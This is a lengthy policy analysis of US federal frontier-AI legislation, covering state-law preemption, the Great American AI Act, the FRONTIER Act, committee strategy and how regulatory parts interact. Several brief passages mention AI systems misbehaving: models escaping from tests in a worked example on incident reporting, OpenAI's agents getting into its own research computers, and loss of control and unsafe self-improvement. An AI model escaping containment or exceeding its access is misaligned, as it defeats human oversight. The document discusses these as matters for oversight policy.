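The main argument for a ceiling is that companies cannot afford to follow 50 sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Nearly all of the estimate therefore depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. The estimate also covers all kinds of state AI laws, 131 of which passed in 2025, so it is little help in judging the cost of the three frontier laws.

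Those three laws are similar enough that their combined cost is probably small for the companies they cover. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that New York's act aligns with California's instead of adding to a patchwork of state rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine says that the two laws and Illinois's together effectively set a national compliance standard.

Suppose each of the three laws costs Bigco $1 million a year in lawyers and staff. The $3 million total is about 0.01 percent of its average yearly revenue. If a startup earns $4 million a year from hiring software and spends $20,000 a year on compliance in each of 20 states, it spends $400,000, a tenth of its revenue. The FRONTIER Act's clause would relieve Bigco but do almost nothing for the startup, because states would keep their rules on how employers use AI.

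The clearest conflicts that Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, described at a December panel came from online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). These conflicts are a good reason for a federal standard on age checks, but they too are not a good reason to replace frontier safety laws.

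The cost argument could get stronger if California assigned auditors and capped AI research while New York and Illinois adopted different standards, because following the strictest state's rules might no longer satisfy the others. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argued in May that delay also makes preemption harder, because states keep passing different laws that a federal one would have to displace, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

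### States as laboratories

States can try rules that Congress later copies or avoids, as has already happened with frontier AI. The June draft took much of its structure from the state laws, and Illinois added audits that California had left out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, including federal policy. The companies' public safety plans are among the first results.

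Critics object that one state's experiment with AI rules affects everyone. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, told Reason that once "the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute expects any comprehensive California AI law to become the national standard in practice because so many AI companies and customers are there.

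This objection also limits what states can learn from the experiments. If the same handful of developers must follow all three laws, nobody can compare audited companies in Illinois with unaudited ones in California. States can still learn practical things, such as whether enough qualified auditors exist or whether reports filed within 72 hours are too incomplete to use. They are less likely to learn whether a rule prevents catastrophes, because catastrophes are rare and would cross state lines.

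Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the failed Utah bill, accepts part of this argument. He told the December panel that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. But he opposed a three-year freeze, calling three years "a lifetime in AI."

### Do states race each other?

Supporters of federal rules worry about a race to regulate, in which each governor wants the toughest law. Reporting deadlines fit this pattern. California set a deadline of 15 days, New York and Illinois set 72 hours, and California may move to 48 hours next year. But New York's amendments moved its law closer to California's, which suggests states also see value in matching each other.

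The opposite fear is that states will weaken their rules to attract AI companies. A transparency law gives companies little reason to move, because a developer that leaves California still wants to sell there. But if California limited internal research, for example by capping the use of AI to design new models, a company might move that work to a data center in Texas and keep selling its products in California, unless California could apply the cap to any developer doing business in the state.

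That is a good reason for Congress to set at least a floor on internal research. It is a weaker reason for a ceiling, since a state that wants stricter rules bears some of the loss if the work leaves. Companies' preferences also change. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI, which opposed California's legislation in 2024, now wants the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing.

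### When a court strikes only half of the law

A federal ceiling replaces state rules with federal ones, but a court could strike down the federal rules and leave the ban on state rules in place. Developers might challenge the duty to publish safety plans as compelled speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they moderate certain content. If developers won a similar case against a federal AI law, the court would have to decide whether the invalid part was severable, meaning that the rest of the law, including the ban on state rules, could stand without it.

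Courts usually try to keep whatever parts of a law remain valid. If a court struck down a law's federal duties but kept its ban on state rules, developers could be free of both federal and state duties until Congress acted, and 41 senators could block action with a filibuster.

States would have a constitutional argument against this outcome. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalizing sports betting. It held that Congress cannot simply order state legislatures not to pass laws, and that preemption must rest on a federal law that regulates private parties or gives them rights. If the federal duties were gone, the remaining ban on state AI rules would look much like an order to the states. But developers could argue that the ban gives them a federal right to build AI without state interference, as the airline law gives airlines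 a right to set their own fares. The same uncertainty applies to a moratorium with no federal rules.

Federal law has left a similar gap in health insurance. A 1974 law on employee benefits blocks many state lawsuits against employers' health plans, and patients who sue under the federal law can generally recover only the denied benefit, not damages for an injury the denial caused.

Congress could avoid the problem by adding a sentence that ends the ban on state rules if a court blocks the federal duties. It should also have the ban and the federal duties start on the same date. Suppose the FRONTIER Act became law on July 1, 2027 and displaced state rules immediately. Large developers would have until July 1, 2028 to publish a federal safety plan, and Bigco's verification organization might not start work until January 2029. In the meantime, California could no longer enforce its rules on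 safety plans, and the Illinois audits due to begin in January 2028 would never start.

A federal floor is much less vulnerable to both problems. If a court struck down the federal duty, or the duty had not yet begun, a state law would remain in force because it would be more protective than no federal rule.

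## Bills that combine the three goals

In 2025 Congress twice declined to limit state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. A combined bill can avoid that problem by giving each side something it wants. The most detailed one so far is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026, with two more members from each party. It would mainly trade a three-year freeze on state laws about building AI models for federal audits of the largest developers. Three more titles offer something to workers, security officials and universities.

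### Title I: audits, a freeze and money for CAISI

Title I of the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) contains most of its safety provisions. It would require a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to publish a safety plan. A licensed verification organization would examine the plan and the company's compliance twice a year. Bigco, the invented company with $70 billion in revenue over three years, would have to meet these requirements. Midco would only have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Smallco would have no obligations, because the draft exempts developers with $50 million or less in yearly revenue. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of this title, would require more of both Midco and Smallco.

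The schedule favors the developers. The freeze on state law would start immediately, but developers would have a year to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor, so for up to a year no rule on safety plans could be enforced. Bigco would then go through audits at about months 12, 18, 24 and 30. The freeze and the developers' duties would both expire three years after enactment, so the industry and its critics would each lose something if Congress didn't renew the deal.

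The draft would make CAISI stable enough to plan ahead, though it too would expire after three years. It authorizes $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029, ten times the center's current budget, and would let CAISI pay technical experts up to the vice president's salary. Some of the center's work would serve security, since it would also assess foreign models and how quickly competitors adopt them.

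The draft only authorizes the $300 million. As a backup, it would let CAISI charge large developers and auditors fees to cover its costs, and spend the money without a further vote in Congress. If ten companies split $100 million a year in fees equally, each would pay $10 million, about four hours of Bigco's revenue.

Employees who report violations would get the same remedies as in Obernolte's separate whistleblower bill. The draft also covers contractors and protects people who raise a problem with their own supervisor. Companies could not use employment contracts or arbitration clauses to take these rights away. The protections would not expire, unlike the audits.

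Smaller provisions serve other constituencies. The Government Accountability Office would list federal rules that hold back AI, and the Commerce Department would study whether officials pressure AI companies over content, a conservative priority. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also describes higher fines for fraud and extra penalties for using AI to impersonate federal officials.

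### Workers, cybersecurity and research

Title II would give workers information but almost no money. Federal law already requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. When AI was a "substantial factor," the draft would also require the notice to describe the AI and estimate what share of the job losses it caused. Employers would decide for themselves whether AI was a substantial factor, so a company that feared bad publicity could understate AI's role.

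The Labor Department would also publish yearly employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations that AI might change, looking two, four and eight years ahead. Each forecast would be a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would expect about 6 of 15 outcomes to fall outside their ranges. The department would have to publish its accuracy scores. For workers who lose their jobs, the draft offers only a study of a possible assistance program, while schools and colleges would get grants for AI lessons, scholarships, and up to eight centers at community colleges and career schools.

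Title III is about security. It would extend the Cybersecurity Act of 2015 until 2035, so that companies could keep sharing information about attacks without fear of antitrust suits. It would also offer grants to the people who maintain widely used open-source software, and require large frontier developers to give them access to AI models for security work, as Anthropic did voluntarily with Mythos. Its only measure on stolen model weights is a required report.

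Title IV would support innovation with facilities for testing AI, research prizes, public data sets and a permanent version of the national research computing program. American officials would also form coalitions with like-minded governments to promote technical standards. China could join these coalitions only if the US trade representative certified that China followed World Trade Organization rules.

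The package leaves out several major disputes, including copyright, AI bias and child safety. Zweifel-Keegan attributes the lack of child safety rules to separate work already under way in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Who objected

Most of the public objections were to Title I, including its freeze on state laws. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, rejected any attempt to stop states from protecting workers, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Brad Carson, who leads ARI, said that restricting state lawmakers would be "a generational mistake" because states have acted on technology while Congress stalled. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter," the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports.

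House Democrats were divided over the draft. Trahan and two colleagues backed it, but the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the audits, telling the Washington Examiner that they could expose companies' trade secrets. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen worried instead that the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. The fees might address that concern if CAISI could hire quickly. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, supported the audits but still wanted states to lead.

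The bargain therefore pleased few of the groups it was meant to attract. Safety groups and at least one industry group disliked what their own side would have to give up.

### Why the sponsors split it

On July 23, seven weeks after the release, the sponsors introduced the frontier safety part separately as the FRONTIER Act. The main practical reason was to involve fewer committees. As one bill, the draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena. The FRONTIER Act went to two, according to House records. If each committee independently had an 80 percent chance of acting in time, the chance that all of them would do so would be about 17 percent with eight committees and 64 percent with two. The real difference is probably smaller because House leaders can set deadlines for committees.

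The sponsors also wanted a narrower bill. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said advice from researchers and civil society groups had improved the bill, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted one that could pass in this Congress, according to the Office of Jay Obernolte. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the newly disclosed Hugging Face attack as the kind of incident the bill would make public. ARI considered the new bill an improvement but said it still needed critical changes.

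Most of the other parts went to the House Science Committee, where they met little opposition. The committee lists ten AI bills from its June markup, the meeting at which members amend and vote on bills. None received more than one opposing vote. Most direct agencies to write voluntary standards, pay for education or support research, and they require little of companies.

But the sponsors also lost some of the package's contents by splitting it. Republicans and Democrats had both backed the draft's community college centers, yet an amendment to include them failed in committee. An amendment to make permanent a program that helps less research-intensive universities work on AI also failed. Obernolte offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise CAISI's authorization to $100 million. Rep. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, supported the ten bills but complained that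 Republicans had blocked proposals on young people's exposure to AI and on data centers.

Splitting the bill also weakens the original trade, because supporters of the popular research and education bills no longer have a reason to accept audits if those bills pass alone. Obernolte planned to recombine the pieces for a floor vote in December, but by then Trahan was rewriting the safety part without him.

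### Three other packages

Obernolte had already introduced an easier package with Ted Lieu on April 27. The American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516, combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals based on the work of the 2024 House task force that the two led, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). It mainly supports innovation, through research computing, prizes, training and help for small businesses. Its main safety measures are whistleblower protection, a right to sue over sexually explicit deepfakes, and voluntary tracking of AI incidents.

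The House's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) would write CAISI into law for six years but authorizes only $10 million, and only for 2027. The center could not regulate anyone or make companies share data. Developers would therefore give up very little and states nothing. ARI's president, who opposed the June draft, called this package thoughtful, according to MacKenzie's *Representatives Lieu, Obernolte Introduce AI Bill*.

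The *American Leadership in AI Act* went to seven committees (GovInfo, 2026). The tax-writing committee probably got it because it includes a tax credit for cybersecurity training, and the Agriculture Committee because it includes a section on farm research. Each such addition wins a supporter but may also send the bill to another committee that can delay it.

Senator Marsha Blackburn released a nearly 300-page draft of her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act on March 18, while running for governor of Tennessee. She had criticized Ted Cruz and others for trying to limit state rules without a federal law, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). Her bill is meant to protect children, creators, conservatives and communities. It would require AI developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and it includes two of her earlier bills, the Kids Online Safety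 Act and the NO FAKES Act, according to Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

Blackburn's draft would benefit parents and artists most. Its repeal of Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, would make those platforms the biggest losers. AI companies would get less relief from state rules than the draft's title suggests. In *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns clients that many state laws on AI audits, bias and transparency might survive.

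Two days later, on March 20, the White House published its own list of requests to Congress. It covers children's safety, data centers, scams and national security, according to DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also asks for grants and tax incentives to help small businesses use AI, and asks that national security agencies have enough expertise to understand frontier models. The law firm Alston & Bird finds that the framework differs from Blackburn's draft on copyright, developers' liability and Section 230.

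The White House told Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, which is hard to reconcile with the June draft's plan for Commerce Department regulations and licensed auditors. But President Trump's June order on testing suggests that his position had changed by the time the draft came out.

| | Great American AI Act (June) | American Leadership in AI Act (April) | Blackburn draft (March) | White House list (March) |
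|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on AI developers | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, whistleblower protection | Whistleblower protection; standards stay voluntary | Duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users | No new regulator; existing agencies and industry standards |
| State AI laws | Three-year freeze on laws about building models | No change | Overrides laws on catastrophic risk | Overrides laws that impose "undue burdens" |
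| Children | AI lessons in schools | AI lessons in schools | Kids Online Safety Act | Protection from AI-related harm |
| Fake images and voices | Penalties for impersonating federal officials | The same, plus a right to sue over explicit fakes | NO FAKES Act | Protection against unauthorized digital copies of people |
| Federal agencies | CAISI at $100 million a year for three years; research computing | CAISI at $10 million for one year; research computing | Could buy only "unbiased" AI | More expertise in national security agencies |

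More packages are coming. According to Crowell & Moring, Mark Warner's July framework would have NIST lead AI model testing and would fund worker retraining with revenue linked to data centers. Maria Cantwell's framework would require companies to report losses of control and unsafe self-improvement. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, joins the House in January with plans for independently verified federal safety standards.

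### One bill, many bills or a rider

A single large bill lets members of Congress trade concessions. For example, a Republican who wants fewer state rules can agree to audits if a Democrat who wants audits agrees to preempt some of those rules. The risk is that each controversial part adds opponents to the whole bill.

A series of small bills avoids that. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks some AI measures, such as stronger protection for model weights, could get 70 to 90 votes in the Senate. He thinks whistleblower protection and incident reporting might also have very large majorities. Small bills still compete for floor time, though. The House Science Committee approved its bills unanimously, but they had not reached the floor by mid-September, even after 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards.

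A rider, a provision attached to a must-pass bill, does not need its own floor time. Congress is considering the chip measures this way, as part of the defense bill. Riders work best for narrow provisions that the relevant committee leaders accept, since any of those leaders can usually keep an item out. Negotiators left preemption out of last year's defense bill, and a full audit system would probably meet the same resistance.

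Spending bills can carry a different kind of rider, a ban on using money for a particular purpose. Since December 2014 Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws. The ban does not change drug law and must be renewed regularly, but it has mostly kept federal prosecutors away from people who follow their state's rules. Congress could use the same method to stop the department's task force from suing over state AI laws, without first settling what federal AI law should be. CAISI would also have to get most of its money through spending bills if Congress did not let it charge fees.

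The current Congress has very little time left to pass any of these bills. If Congress adjourns before the president's ten days to act on a bill run out, he can kill the bill by not signing it, and Congress cannot override him. That risk applies to any bill that reaches him after about December 22.

### The votes from January

In the new House, Democrats could lose about 40 of their own votes and still pass a bill without Republican help. In the Senate, where ending debate takes 60 votes, all 56 Democrats would need 4 of the 44 Republicans to join them, or 9 if five Democrats refused to accept preemption. Wiblin counts Josh Hawley and John Kennedy of Louisiana among the Republican leaders on AI, and he thinks 60 votes are probably within reach.

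Overriding a veto would take a quarter of the Senate's Republicans and about 18 percent of the House's, with every Democrat on board. Recent votes show how high that bar is:

- The energy permitting law was bipartisan, yet at the same turnouts an override would have needed 64 senators and 284 representatives, 2 and 35 more than voted for it.
- Last year's defense bill passed with comfortably more than two-thirds in each chamber.

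A defense bill with AI provisions therefore has a much better chance of surviving a veto than an AI bill alone. The president also has a strong reason to sign it, because a veto would leave the president without a defense policy law. President Trump still vetoed the fiscal 2021 bill.

The president could also have reason to sign a bill that included something he wanted, most obviously preemption of state laws. But a preemption clause strong enough to win his signature could lose Democratic votes, while a federal minimum that lets states go further could lose Republican ones. Wiblin doubts that Congress could now override a veto of strong safety rules without weakening them, and expects that only another incident as shocking as the Hugging Face attack would change this.

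### Committees and hearings

In the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee is the most important one for frontier safety because it has the main claim to jurisdiction over the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte and Trahan, who wrote the bill, both sit on the committee, but neither is in its leadership, so the committee's next chair will have more say over the bill than they will.

A special panel could address safety, security and innovation together if it had real power over legislation. The House climate committee of 2019 to 2022 held hearings and published recommendations but could not write bills or issue its own subpoenas. In 2002, the House had a nine-member select committee merge other committees' proposals for a Department of Homeland Security, and Congress enacted the result that November. A joint committee could go further, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did from 1946 to 1977, when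 it could send legislation to both the House and the Senate. The current proposals for an AI panel would matter most if they copied the homeland security or atomic energy committee, but giving a panel such powers would also give the chairs of existing committees reason to resist.

Congress can hold hearings without creating a new committee, winning 60 Senate votes or getting the president's signature. From January, Democratic majorities can call company executives to testify under oath and demand internal documents. Lau and colleagues report that incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, chip sales, data centers and the industry's ties to the White House. Senator Edward Markey has suggested that Congress will issue many subpoenas.

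The most useful questions would be ones that voluntary reports don't answer. Wiblin suggests asking how OpenAI's agents got into its own research computers, which models each company is now training and with how much computing power, and whether any company has hidden embarrassing safety results. Lawmakers could use the answers to set a sensible reporting threshold or to see which incidents a bill would miss.

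If a witness defies a subpoena, Congress can vote to hold the witness in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. A private company has less room to resist than a White House official, who can claim executive privilege, but it can still negotiate for months. Members may also prefer a televised argument to a long list of technical questions.

Hearings sometimes lead to laws quickly, even in a divided government. In August 2000 the tire maker Firestone recalled millions of tires after fatal crashes, many involving Ford Explorers. In September a Republican Congress held hearings on what the two companies had known. By November 1 President Clinton, a Democrat, had signed a law requiring vehicle and tire makers to warn regulators early of possible defects, including by reporting claims and complaints from abroad. That law was narrow, and the deaths had made the problem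 impossible to dispute. An incident reporting law for AI would be a similar measure, and Congress already has the Hugging Face attack to investigate.

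## How measures help or undercut one another

A law can fail even if each of its parts would work alone, because one part can weaken another. The usual worry about combined bills is that their safety rules will slow the innovation they fund. Most of the evidence on this comes from Europe, which regulates technology companies more heavily than the United States does.

### Does regulation slow innovation?

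The best evidence that regulation can reduce investment concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compares venture capital deals before and after the law, in Europe and the United States, and in industries that rely heavily on data and those that don't. The comparison between industries separates the law's effect from any general slump in European investment. In the data-heavy European industries, financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 percent relative to the comparison groups.

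Part of that decline probably reflects a change in whom Americans invested with. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, reports that Americans more often joined deals led by Europeans. Deals led by Americans still fell by 21 percent, most sharply for ventures that depend on data. New ventures that had never raised money lost more than those that had. European investors did not significantly reduce their deals, and the American decline eased over time.

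These results have little relevance to a company like Bigco, the invented developer with $70 billion in revenue over three years. The GDPR covers almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, and it hurt little-known startups with distant investors. The heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act would apply to only a handful of companies that investors already know well. The European results are more relevant to a young company nearing a compute threshold, since investors might prefer a company that stays below it.

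Most estimates of what the EU's AI Act will cost are forecasts. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance and €3,000 to €7,500 to verify, a total of 5 to 9 percent of its value. A company without a quality management system might also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, put the Act's total cost at €31 billion over five years. The researchers who produced the original cost figures replied that this estimate treated the least prepared companies as typical.

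Few companies had tested these forecasts by November 2025. That month, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards were late. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, argues that postponing key sections of the AI Act would weaken the EU, whose rules often become global standards.

Research on the EU's AI Act has produced mixed results. Data on over 55,000 AI startups show that fewer formed in the EU, relative to the United States, after the Commission proposed the law in April 2021. Approvals of AI medical devices did not change significantly. In a survey described in Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements,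 while 60 percent said they had not.

Larger companies may gain from AI regulation. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examined share prices around the April 2021 proposal of the EU's AI Act. Companies that had a deep EU presence and were hiring quickly for AI earned higher returns, apparently because investors valued their experience with European rules. This may be the European finding that best fits the largest American developers, but it isn't evidence that the law helped innovation, because a rule can raise a company's value by making it harder for others to compete.

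*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that regulation need not reduce innovation. It cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies which found that environmental rules consistently drive innovation, often because companies look for cheaper ways to comply. But pollution rules usually set measurable targets, and frontier AI has few of those. The paper also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors called clear regulation the main catalyst for growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

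*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses a formal model to examine who pays for safety when one company supplies an AI model and others build products on it. It assumes that customers demand a certain level of safety and that each product company adds whatever the supplier has left out. If a law makes the supplier provide more, each product company needs to add less. A rule for large developers can therefore save startups money, though a very strict one might drive the supplier out of the market. Engine, a startup advocacy group, points out in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that rules on the largest AI models also affect the startups that build on them. Under the formal model's assumptions, some of those effects could be good.

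For the largest developers, a delayed release usually costs much more than the paperwork.

### Parts that help each other

Incident reports can help officials decide when to stop a model. Suppose 1 in 100 frontier models would cause a $100 billion disaster if nobody stopped it. A 45-day shutdown is worth its cost only if it removes at least a 6 percent chance of such a disaster, so officials who knew nothing else about Bigco's model would have no good reason to shut it down. Now suppose half of the dangerous models escape from a test at some point, while 1 in 20 harmless ones do. Of 10,000 models, 50 dangerous ones and 495 harmless ones would escape. A report of an escape would raise the chance that the model is dangerous from 1 percent to about 9 percent, enough to justify a shutdown.

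The FRONTIER Act requires the verification organizations of the largest companies, such as Bigco, to alert the Secretary of Commerce to an imminent catastrophic risk, but nobody has to pass on a report from Midco or Smallco. The threat of a shutdown also gives every company a reason to describe an escape as minor. Congress could weaken that incentive by reducing penalties for companies that report promptly, but it should not promise that a report will never lead to an order.

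Better information matters because a mistaken shutdown also hurts the model's users. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, for about four weeks. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, the investment firm Mirova's summary of a study by Jeremy Bertomeu and three colleagues, reports that shares of the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7 percent during the ban. That gap may partly reflect investors' fear of a longer ban, but it suggests that customers bear much of the cost of a sudden stop.

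Public research can supply the tests that auditors need. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that whoever defines a benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. If developers supply both the measurements and the expertise, a neutral law could end up enforcing the industry's preferences. Public grants could pay for independent validation, and a government office could publish the methods and have the final say over them.

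The FRONTIER Act in one respect discourages the department from publishing test methods. Before issuing a final emergency order, the Secretary must apply any methods the department has published that are relevant to the danger. A Secretary who had published none could skip that step. Congress could address this by setting a deadline for publishing the methods.

Export controls can make domestic safety rules less harmful to American competitiveness. Suppose a safety review delays each of Bigco's releases by one month. If its closest Chinese competitor is seven months behind, the review cuts Bigco's lead by a seventh. If the competitor had more chips and were only three months behind, the same review would cut the lead by a third. The delays would not add up from one model to the next, because Bigco could work on the next model during the review. Safety rules can also support export controls.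 Requiring developers to guard their model weights makes it harder for a rival to steal a model that it lacks the chips to train.

### Parts that get in each other's way

Outside assessors need to see how a model works, but each person given access to its weights adds a risk that they will leak. If each person with access had a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of leaking the weights, on purpose or through a stolen password, the yearly risk with 40 employees would be about 2 percent. Adding 60 assessors would raise it to about 5 percent.

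Assessors can avoid most of this risk by running their experiments on the developer's own computers instead of taking a copy of the model. The version of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives lets a company restrict its yearly auditor in order to protect national security. The company can restrict the verification organization, which sees more, only in ways "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information." Weights are trade secrets, so Bigco could probably still protect them, but Congress could remove the doubt by listing theft by foreign governments as a reason to restrict access. The organization must describe any serious limit on its access in its report, so readers would know what it had not seen.

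Disclosure creates a similar conflict. Companies need to hide details that would help attackers, but Khan warns that exceptions for security and trade secrets are broad enough to cover almost anything. The FRONTIER Act lets officials ask the Under Secretary to review redactions in a verification report, but it has no similar procedure for the yearly audit. Even confidential reports would become a target for spies. State attorneys general who sign up would receive incident reports, so dozens of offices might have to protect them. Congress could require developers to send a full report to one secure office and only a shorter one to the states until the developer has repaired the flaw.

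Another conflict arises when one office must both promote and police an industry. The House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill in June that would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the Commerce Department. The center could reasonably do both jobs while its standards are voluntary. Doing both would be harder if Congress also let it license auditors or delay releases, because an official who wants to increase AI exports has a reason to overlook a problem.

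Congress has separated promoting an industry from regulating its safety before. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until a 1974 law split it up. In 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people, Congress removed promoting aviation from the Federal Aviation Administration's mission. The FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department promotes American exports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the Secretary would also appoint the new Under Secretary, without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. An independent regulator would avoid the conflict between promotion and safety, but would have to compete with CAISI for the same few experts.

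Thresholds that exempt small companies can also miss dangerous models. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months in the decade to 2023. At that rate, a little over two years after a model was trained with 10^26 operations, a company could match it with a tenth as much computing.

The FRONTIER Act's threshold may also cover some small companies by accident, because the bill counts the computing used in a model's original training toward the total for any later modification. A startup that downloads a public model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and adapts it with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing might count as a frontier developer. Congress could exempt minor modifications and use a short test for hacking and weapons skills to find dangerous models below the threshold.

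Khan also points out that once people run a model with public weights on their own computers, its developer cannot see what goes wrong, so requiring the developer to report incidents does little. Researchers and victims would have to report them instead.

### What has to exist first

Some requirements can start as soon as a bill becomes law, while others depend on tools or people that do not exist yet. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework. It would turn the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into national ones, have CAISI test the most capable models before release, and bar states from regulating the same risks. Khan argues that the blueprint looks like a list of duties but is really a sequence. The table summarizes what its main parts would need:

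| Requirement | What has to exist first |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Little, because older laws provide models |
| Safety plans and reports on new models | A standard format; companies already publish examples |
| Incident reports | A clear definition of an incident |
| Outside audits | Common standards and enough qualified auditors |
| Government tests before release | Test methods, classified computers, and staff with security clearances |
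| Monitoring of AI that improves itself | An agreed way to measure it |

Khan warns that a new office asked to develop all of this at once could easily fall behind. Because there are only about five frontier developers, she suggests Congress consider having the government do the assessments itself, which could be faster than creating a private auditing industry.

Europe's late standards show the risk of setting a start date for requirements before the tools to meet them are ready. Congress could let simpler requirements take effect immediately and tie each harder one to a milestone, such as the publication of a test method. But a milestone with no deadline could delay a requirement indefinitely, so each would need a backup, such as temporary government assessments.

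### Laws that start or end on different dates

A bill can override state law the day the president signs it, because doing so requires no new tools. The FRONTIER Act could therefore leave a gap in incident reporting, as well as in safety plans and audits, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the channel through which developers must report. A company that lost control of a model in the third month might not have to report the loss to any government, unless the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

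State lawmakers made a similar objection to the earlier Great American AI Act, warning in a letter that the draft would override state laws without putting a federal framework in their place, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supported much of the FRONTIER Act but asked Congress to leave state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*.

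Congress could preempt state AI rules one duty at a time. California's reporting rule could end when the federal reporting channel opens, and the Illinois audit rule could end when the first licensed verification organization starts work. Companies that want to avoid state audits would then have a reason to help qualified organizations get licenses.

Expiry dates also matter because 41 senators can block a renewal. If the federal duties expired before the ban on state rules, developers would face neither federal duties nor state rules, and the industry would have little reason to support renewal. If the ban expired first, developers would face both, so supporters of regulation would have more leverage. The Great American AI Act would avoid both problems by ending the ban and the duties together after three years. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date for either, and Americans for Responsible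 Innovation objects that it would restrict states permanently.

The June draft still had mismatched dates elsewhere. If it became law on July 1, 2027, its audits would run until July 2030, but its authorization of $100 million a year for CAISI would end in September 2029. Fees might have to cover the last nine months of audits. The draft would also extend the law on sharing information about cyberattacks until 2035. Objections to CISA have helped hold up a long renewal of that law, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Supporters of that law would therefore get the long renewal they badly want in 2027, and would have no need to trade votes for it when the audits came up for renewal in 2030.

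### One model release under three packages

Congress could build three quite different laws from the same parts:

| Part | Safety-first | Security-first | Innovation-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | 30 days for all catastrophic risks; developer must fix problems | 30 days by the NSA for hacking and weapons risks; developer must fix problems | Voluntary |
| Incident reports | To the Commerce Department within 72 hours | To the NSA, in secret | Voluntary |
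| Outside assessors | Private firms with wide access | Government staff only | None |
| Protection of weights | Company's own plan | Federal minimum, including a cap on outgoing traffic | Company's own plan |
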